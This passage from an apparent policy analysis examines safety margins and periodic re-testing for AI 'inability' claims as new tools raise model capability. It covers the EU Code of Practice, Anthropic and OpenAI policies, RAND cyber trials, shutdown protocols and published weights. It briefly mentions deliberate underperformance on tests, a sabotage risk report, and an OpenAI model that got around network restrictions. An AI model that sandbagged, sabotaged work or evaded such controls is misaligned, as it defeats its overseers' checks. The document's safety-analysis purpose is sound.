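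A scale suits this purpose if the same improvement adds about the same amount wherever a model starts. None of these scales does this on the Naptime results, in which one harness multiplied GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by about four and GPT-4 Turbo's by about 35. Barnes told Filan that the lack of a good vertical axis was the main obstacle to measuring margins. METR tried to provide one with the time horizon, in which each difficulty level covers tasks four times as long as the level below. However, METR said in the protocol that it had not tested whether the measure rises smoothly.

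The choice of past cases matters even more than the scale. On the log-odds scale, an evaluator would set the pass mark at 2.1% or 5.5% using the two usually quoted gains, but at 41% using METR's harness result. It seems reasonable to count only cases in which the "before" test resembles the evaluator's own. That would exclude the jump to 71%, which started from a weak baseline, but not the Incalmo comparison. It would also give evaluators a reason to test carefully, because careful testing would allow a smaller margin. But the evaluator decides which cases are relevant, and a company that wants to release a model will find reasons to exclude those with large gains.

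### The clauses in force

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits developers who sign it to safety margins. The Code is voluntary, but it describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act's legal obligations for makers of the most capable models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter may also indicate what governments elsewhere will expect.

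Signatories define risk tiers by what a model can do, and include a safety margin when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and safeguards that fail. The text mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as a consideration, which in practice means knowing how far earlier test results fell short of what people later got out of the models. Without a record of such cases, a developer has little to base the margin on.

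The Code gives no figure or scale for the margin and no list of past gains to count. The European Commission instead relies on disclosure. Before selling a model, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable, details the margins, and names the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. A company could meet the last requirement by writing that its conclusion fails if a new tool raises the score by more than ten points. That would be much more useful than calling the margin "appropriate". METR (2025) repeats the phrase "appropriate safety margins" in its example of a framework that follows the Code.

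Some vagueness is defensible, since a fixed number would suit some tests and be absurd for others. The first version of Anthropic's policy did set a number, a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In an October 2024 review, still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. The company said its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence, so it had used rough predictions and judged the risk minimal. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

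The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires arguments instead. Its recommendations for the whole industry say that a developer should make "a strong argument" that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. The thresholds for chemical and biological weapons have no numerical margin. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that companies may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. An argument can cover more than a number can, but is much harder for an outsider to check.

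### What past gains can support

The next tool may improve performance more than any past tool did, however carefully an evaluator chooses the past cases. Suppose the evaluator has a complete record of the gains from n past changes to the harness, and the next change is a random draw from the same population. Each of the n + 1 changes is equally likely to produce the largest gain, so the chance that the new one exceeds every past gain is 1/(n + 1). A margin equal to the largest of 19 past gains would then be too small 5% of the time.

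Attackers will try more than one change. The chance that the best of m future changes beats the best of n past ones is m/(n + m). With 19 past gains and 100 future attempts, the chance is 100/119, or 84%. This assumes that future changes resemble past ones, which is doubtful because Naptime's harness helped one model only a little and a better one a great deal.

Past experience can still support a probability for a limited number of attempts, which is what the weaker kind of inability claim requires. When METR tested GPT-4 before its release, it forecast how soon the public would get more out of the model than METR had. Barnes told Filan that the actual improvement was at the low end of those forecasts. This record covers only one model, and Barnes also said that nobody had good evidence of upper bounds.

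A wide margin requires a very low pass mark, which is hard to test. A model that solves none of forty tasks could still have a true success rate as high as 7.2%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5.5% would take 53 straight failures, and showing that it is below 2.1% would take 142. Many models with no dangerous ability would also fail the test because they would solve a few of the easiest tasks.

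In its protocol, METR addressed this worry by treating the test as an early warning. Instead of banning or locking down a model that fails, the company can pause and build a more thorough test, which may justify a smaller margin. METR recognized that a company allowed to write a new test whenever its model fails the old one will be under heavy pressure to write one that gives the answer it wants. METR's answer was to have independent experts scrutinize the new test, but a company with a release date may not wait for that.

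A narrow margin is easy to pass but covers only small improvements. With a pass mark of 41%, taken from METR's harness result, a model scoring 40% would pass, and a typical new prompt or a slightly better text editor would not push it past the threshold, but a toolkit like Incalmo could push it far past. Readers of "passed with a safety margin" may not realise this, so the report should list named past cases that the margin would have covered and others that it would not.

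The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, about where the threshold belongs and about deliberate underperformance all matter more there. This sliding scale is a better use of the distance between score and threshold than a pass mark, and evaluators can quantify it using a log of past gains.

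Suppose the log contains twenty changes to the harness, with these invented figures. Ten added less than 5 points, five added between 5 and 15, three added between 15 and 30, and two added more than 30. If the threshold is 50%, half of these changes would push a model scoring 45% over it, a quarter would do so for a model at 35%, and a tenth for a model at 20%. With a pass mark of 37%, the last two models would get the same result, although the one at 35% is two and a half times as likely to cross the threshold.

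### When a developer cannot rule it out

A model cannot pass with an adequate safety margin if its score is too close to the threshold or the plausible gain from untested tools is too large. The developer can then treat the model as capable without having shown that it is. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. In September it declared that Astra had met the threshold, so in this case the precaution was not a false alarm.

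In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. But Anthropic also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It published the sabotage report anyway, keeping its inability claim while accepting one of the duties that would apply if the claim were false.

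A developer that says it cannot rule out a capability solves the problem of untested tools in a way that no safety margin can, because its statement stays true when somebody releases a better decompiler. Its safety argument then depends on safeguards, such as restricted access, monitoring and protection of the weights, rather than on the tool list.

Those safeguards also affect people with lawful uses, as when Astra refused more than a quarter of the questions on a biology test. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, so the approach leaves a developer who wants to publish the weights with little option except not to. The AI Security Institute expects arguments from safeguards to keep relying on some inability claims, such as the claim that a model could not cause harm on purpose.

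A developer also cannot treat every model this way without making the label meaningless. A company that sells a large model with safeguards and a small one without them still has to explain why the small one doesn't need them. It will usually say that the small model's scores are too far below the threshold for any plausible tool to close the gap.

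## Repeating the test as tools change

A company that decides no plausible tool could make its small model dangerous is judging by the tools it knows about at the time. It can repeat the test later with whatever tools exist by then. Each result supports the inability claim only until the next test is due, and the claim lapses if the company doesn't run that test.

Limiting an inability claim to a fixed period makes it easier to defend, because a claim that lasts a month has to cover far fewer unknown tools than one that lasts three years. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) call this period the deployment window. The developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe within the window is below some agreed level, such as 0.1%, and needs a new assessment to extend the window.

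Other industries also renew certificates, but usually because the product has changed. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), the safety argument for a conventional system largely holds until the next design change or certification cycle, and aircraft software stays frozen after certification. An AI model may become more dangerous even if its weights stay frozen, because someone outside the company has published a new tool, and the company may not hear about it.

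### A changing deployment as a series of fixed ones

The bounding-adversary method, in which a strong red team stands in for the attacker, works only while conditions stay the same. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer suggests repeating the test as conditions change. The developer describes a fixed deployment that resembles present conditions but errs toward overstating the danger, and the red team tests the model under that description. When harnesses or training methods improve, the developer updates the description and the team tests again. The red team can read the same new research as an amateur attacker, so it should keep its advantage.

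New tools also appear between tests. Stein found that the number of public MCP tools doubled about every two and a half months. At that rate, there would be about 5.3 times as many after six months (2^(6/2.5)), so a test at the start would miss 81% of the tools available at the end. With monthly tests, each test would miss 24% of the tools available by the next one. Most of these tools are irrelevant to any dangerous task, but the evaluator still needs a safety margin for the few that are relevant.

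Testing more often reduces the chance that a powerful tool appears before the next test, but doesn't reduce the gain when one does. In the invented log of twenty harness changes, one in ten was large enough to push a model scoring 20% over a threshold of 50%. If the harness changed once a month, with the same one-in-ten odds each time, the chance of crossing the threshold before the next test would be 10% with monthly tests and 47% (1 − 0.9^6) with tests every six months.

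*Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to building a safety case around a deployment window. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing tests is only part of the evidence. Repeated tests of a model show each time that the testers found nothing. A developer who had also limited what the model learned about biological weapons in training would have a separate reason to expect the model to fail. That reason would still hold after the release of a new analysis program, though perhaps not after the release of a tool that supplied the missing knowledge.

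### RAND's trial and re-test

RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested the same security challenges twice within a year and got very different results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the first study, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned and RAND ran with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three multi-step attack chains, and half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

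On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by five among people with technical backgrounds. The effects on completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI. Half of the participants with AI access met refusals. The trial therefore tested models with safeguards, so it could not have established an inability claim, which has to hold without safeguards.

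In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent harness, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and intervened only to deal with stalled processes. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026 and the re-test four weeks later. The re-test describes what models could do in April, so the trial was already out of date when it was published.

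The trial and the re-test differed in the models, the harness and the role of the human. In the trial, people had up to eight hours with a chatbot and did much of the work themselves, whereas in the re-test the agent ran the attack. To separate the effects, somebody would have to run the 2025 models in Claude Code and give the 2026 models to novices as chatbots.

Other evidence suggests that both the model and the harness mattered. Claude Code was available before the trial began and had done very well in the first of Palisade's contests, so an evaluator who had added it to the trial might have found some of the danger months earlier. But Claude Code had done badly in the second contest, so the harness did not guarantee success with the models of the time. Models have also improved. AISI reports that Mythos Preview succeeds 73% of the time on expert-level tasks that no model could complete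 before April 2025.

If the newer models produced the better results, an inability claim about Opus 4.1 could still be true, because RAND's re-test used a different model. If Claude Code produced them, such a claim was probably false even while the trial was running. An evaluator who wants to know whether an old model has become more dangerous therefore has to test that model again with new tools. This would cost less than $20 for the full set of challenges, if the company still offers the model.

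Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. An evaluator should restore the target to its original state before each run, or the later model will look better than it is. The re-test has other limits. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves, so the conclusion that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same is an inference. The targets had no active defenders, and RAND recommends adding them because its challenges may soon be too easy to measure further progress.

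### What doubling times measure

METR and AISI publish estimates of how quickly the length of task that leading models can complete is doubling. These estimates describe a series of different models, so they don't show how fast a single released model will become dangerous. If the doubling time were four months, the best model available after a year would handle tasks eight times as long as the best model at the start. A model released at the start of that year would still have the same weights, and would improve only as far as new tools, prompts and larger token budgets helped it.

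*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports both kinds of change. Progress on the 32-step attack from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 came from replacing one model with another. Performance also improved with a larger token budget, and an old model can still improve this way after its release.

Better new models can also help an old one indirectly. In work by Xu and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.5 improved a small model's harness. An attacker would usually prefer to use the stronger model itself, but that model may have safeguards that the old one lacks because the old model's developer relied on an inability claim.

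Developers could directly measure how a model's performance changes as tools improve. They would test the same model every three months with the best tools then available, on enough tasks to distinguish real gains from luck. The results would also give them evidence for setting a safety margin, which a doubling time cannot provide.

### How long a dangerous tool goes unnoticed

Suppose an evaluator tests a model every D months, and a tool that takes it over the threshold appears at a random moment between two tests. On average, the tool has been available for half the interval when the next test begins. The company then needs some time, r, to run the test, review the result and act:

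average exposure = D/2 + r

With tests every six months, the tool goes unnoticed for three months on average. The table uses an illustrative response time of one month.

| Months between tests | Average exposure (months) | Longest exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 12 | 7 | 13 |

Testing more often helps less and less, because the response time stays the same. A company that already tests every month would gain more by halving its response time than by testing every two weeks.

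Even a short exposure may be enough for a cyberattack. With Incalmo, a successful attack on a simulated network took less than an hour. A biological project could take months of laboratory work, so the company might cut off access before the attacker finished. The attacker would still keep any instructions the model had already written.

The formula also assumes that the next test includes the dangerous tool. Every test could miss a private tool that the evaluator cannot reproduce.

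### Fixed dates and triggers

A company can re-test on fixed dates or when something happens that might have changed the result. Outsiders can easily check whether it kept to a fixed date, and fixed dates also cover old models that nobody in the company is thinking about. But a deadline can lead to careless work. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that the delay had allowed better elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests.

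By the formula above, this change added a month and a half to the average exposure, but it may still have been an improvement. A rushed test that misses a dangerous tool appears to renew the claim but leaves the model exposed until at least the next test. In the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team acknowledged significant under-elicitation in the earlier tests, but considered the risk low because the scores were far from the thresholds.

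Under the revised policy, Anthropic would also do a full assessment after six months or after a more than fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that accounts for better algorithms. A critic in the same discussion objected that Anthropic had promised only to check "routinely" whether either condition was met. The compute condition tracks further training, so a new decompiler would not trigger it.

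Events that trigger a retest could include the release of a new public harness, a jump on a leaderboard, or an attack that somebody carried out with an AI model. Leaderboard scores vary by chance. Repeated runs of one unchanged coding setup have differed by up to six points, so a three-point trigger would often go off when nothing had changed. Leaderboards also show only what people choose to publish. An incident can reveal a private tool, as when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002's framework, but only after the attacker has used it.

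The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes how adding inexpensive software to Claude Sonnet 5 upset a ranking by the consulting firm Booz Allen. The firm had scored 18 models on their ability to break into a network and take control of it. Sonnet 5 came 15th with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos scored 80. A result like this should prompt a re-test of every model with a low score, because harnesses built for one model often help others.

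A company can combine both methods. Suppose that triggers catch 80% of dangerous tools within a week, and that tests every six months catch the rest. The average delay before the response starts is then about 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.8 months, instead of three with scheduled tests alone. Most of that delay comes from the tools that the triggers miss.

### The duties companies have accepted

Anthropic's current policy has elements of both methods. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company has committed to publishing a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its approach to updates about individual models between those reports. Anthropic says the reports describe the safety of its models at the time of publication, including capabilities, threats and safeguards. In principle, a company could meet a duty to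 report by reviewing old test results, but the report renews an inability claim only if somebody has rerun the tests with current tools.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating models and safeguards during research, during internal use and at external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's own decisions trigger these checks, so a tool published after release by someone outside OpenAI would not by itself trigger one. The checks may change, since Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its main safety policy.

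The EU's Code of Practice could provide triggers for retesting as tools change, since signatories have to name the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would fail. A signatory that names a specific gain in score from a new tool as one of these conditions can watch for it and test again when it happens.

In all these arrangements, the company largely decides when its own claim has lapsed. Clymer and colleagues recommend that independent auditors monitor whether the safety case still holds, and that regulators revoke the certificate immediately if new evidence invalidates it. They also suggest that outside experts write a "risk case", the strongest available argument that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. For an inability claim, those experts could search for new tools that disprove it.

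### Monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown

The template of Goemans and colleagues already contains most of the parts of a re-testing scheme, although it uses them for novel cyberattacks, which nobody can test for in advance. It asks for three kinds of evidence:

- Monitoring: the developer watches how people use the system and follows new methods of attack, with help from government agencies and groups that share information about threats.
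- A revision protocol: a written procedure for updating the safety case when circumstances change.
- An emergency protocol: a procedure and a technical method for taking the system offline quickly if the safety case is failing.

A new tool may make the model better at a conventional attack without producing a novel one. Monitoring for novel attacks could miss such a tool, so the evaluator would have to find it by watching leaderboards and new papers, as the template suggests. The evaluator could extend all three protocols to tools by treating a higher test score as a reason to revise the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises this part of the template for attaching the evidence directly to the claim without an argument connecting them. That argument matters for tools because a company may have all three protocols on paper and still respond too late.

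Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. Harm may happen faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from sale.

The technical step of shutting down a model can be fast. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI has built a system that can stop the output of models in its research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. The slow parts are detecting the problem and deciding to give the order. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around network restrictions in September 2026. So a company will sometimes accept a costly pause, but this one affected internal research, and withdrawing a product that customers pay for could be harder.

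A company whose model fails a repeated test doesn't have to withdraw it. It can add safeguards, limit which customers may use the model, or block the new tool on its own service, and then replace the inability argument with a control argument. These responses are less disruptive than withdrawal, so the company has less incentive to ignore a bad result, but they work only for people who use the model through the company.

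### Weights that nobody can recall

If a new tool such as the student's add-on takes a model over the threshold, a company that runs the model only on its own servers can respond after the next test. If the company has published the weights, people who downloaded them can keep using the model with the add-on, so no re-test can restore the claim, and r in the exposure formula has no upper limit.

Retesting a published model is still useful because it can warn defenders about what attackers can now do and show the developer what to expect from its next release. But retesting is a remedy only if the developer can act on the result. Clymer and colleagues therefore say that a developer that relies on monitoring progress in harnesses must keep the weights secure, so that it can withdraw a system that becomes dangerous.

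Theft creates the same problem, and the developer may not know it has happened. The developer could find the new tool in its next test and restrict its own service within a day, but this would affect only lawful users, because the thief would still be using the stolen copy.

An inability claim usually holds even if the model's weights are stolen. A claim that depends on repeated testing loses part of this robustness because it needs the weights to stay secure, which Clymer and colleagues list as a prerequisite for control arguments. The developer therefore has to include security evidence in a safety case that might otherwise have rested on test scores alone.

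A developer that publishes a model's weights is left with the other option Redwood Research mentions, which is to forecast the improvements before release. The forecast has to cover future tools, training methods and token budgets for as long as anyone might still want to misuse the model. The safety margin has to be correspondingly wide, and the developer can set it only once.
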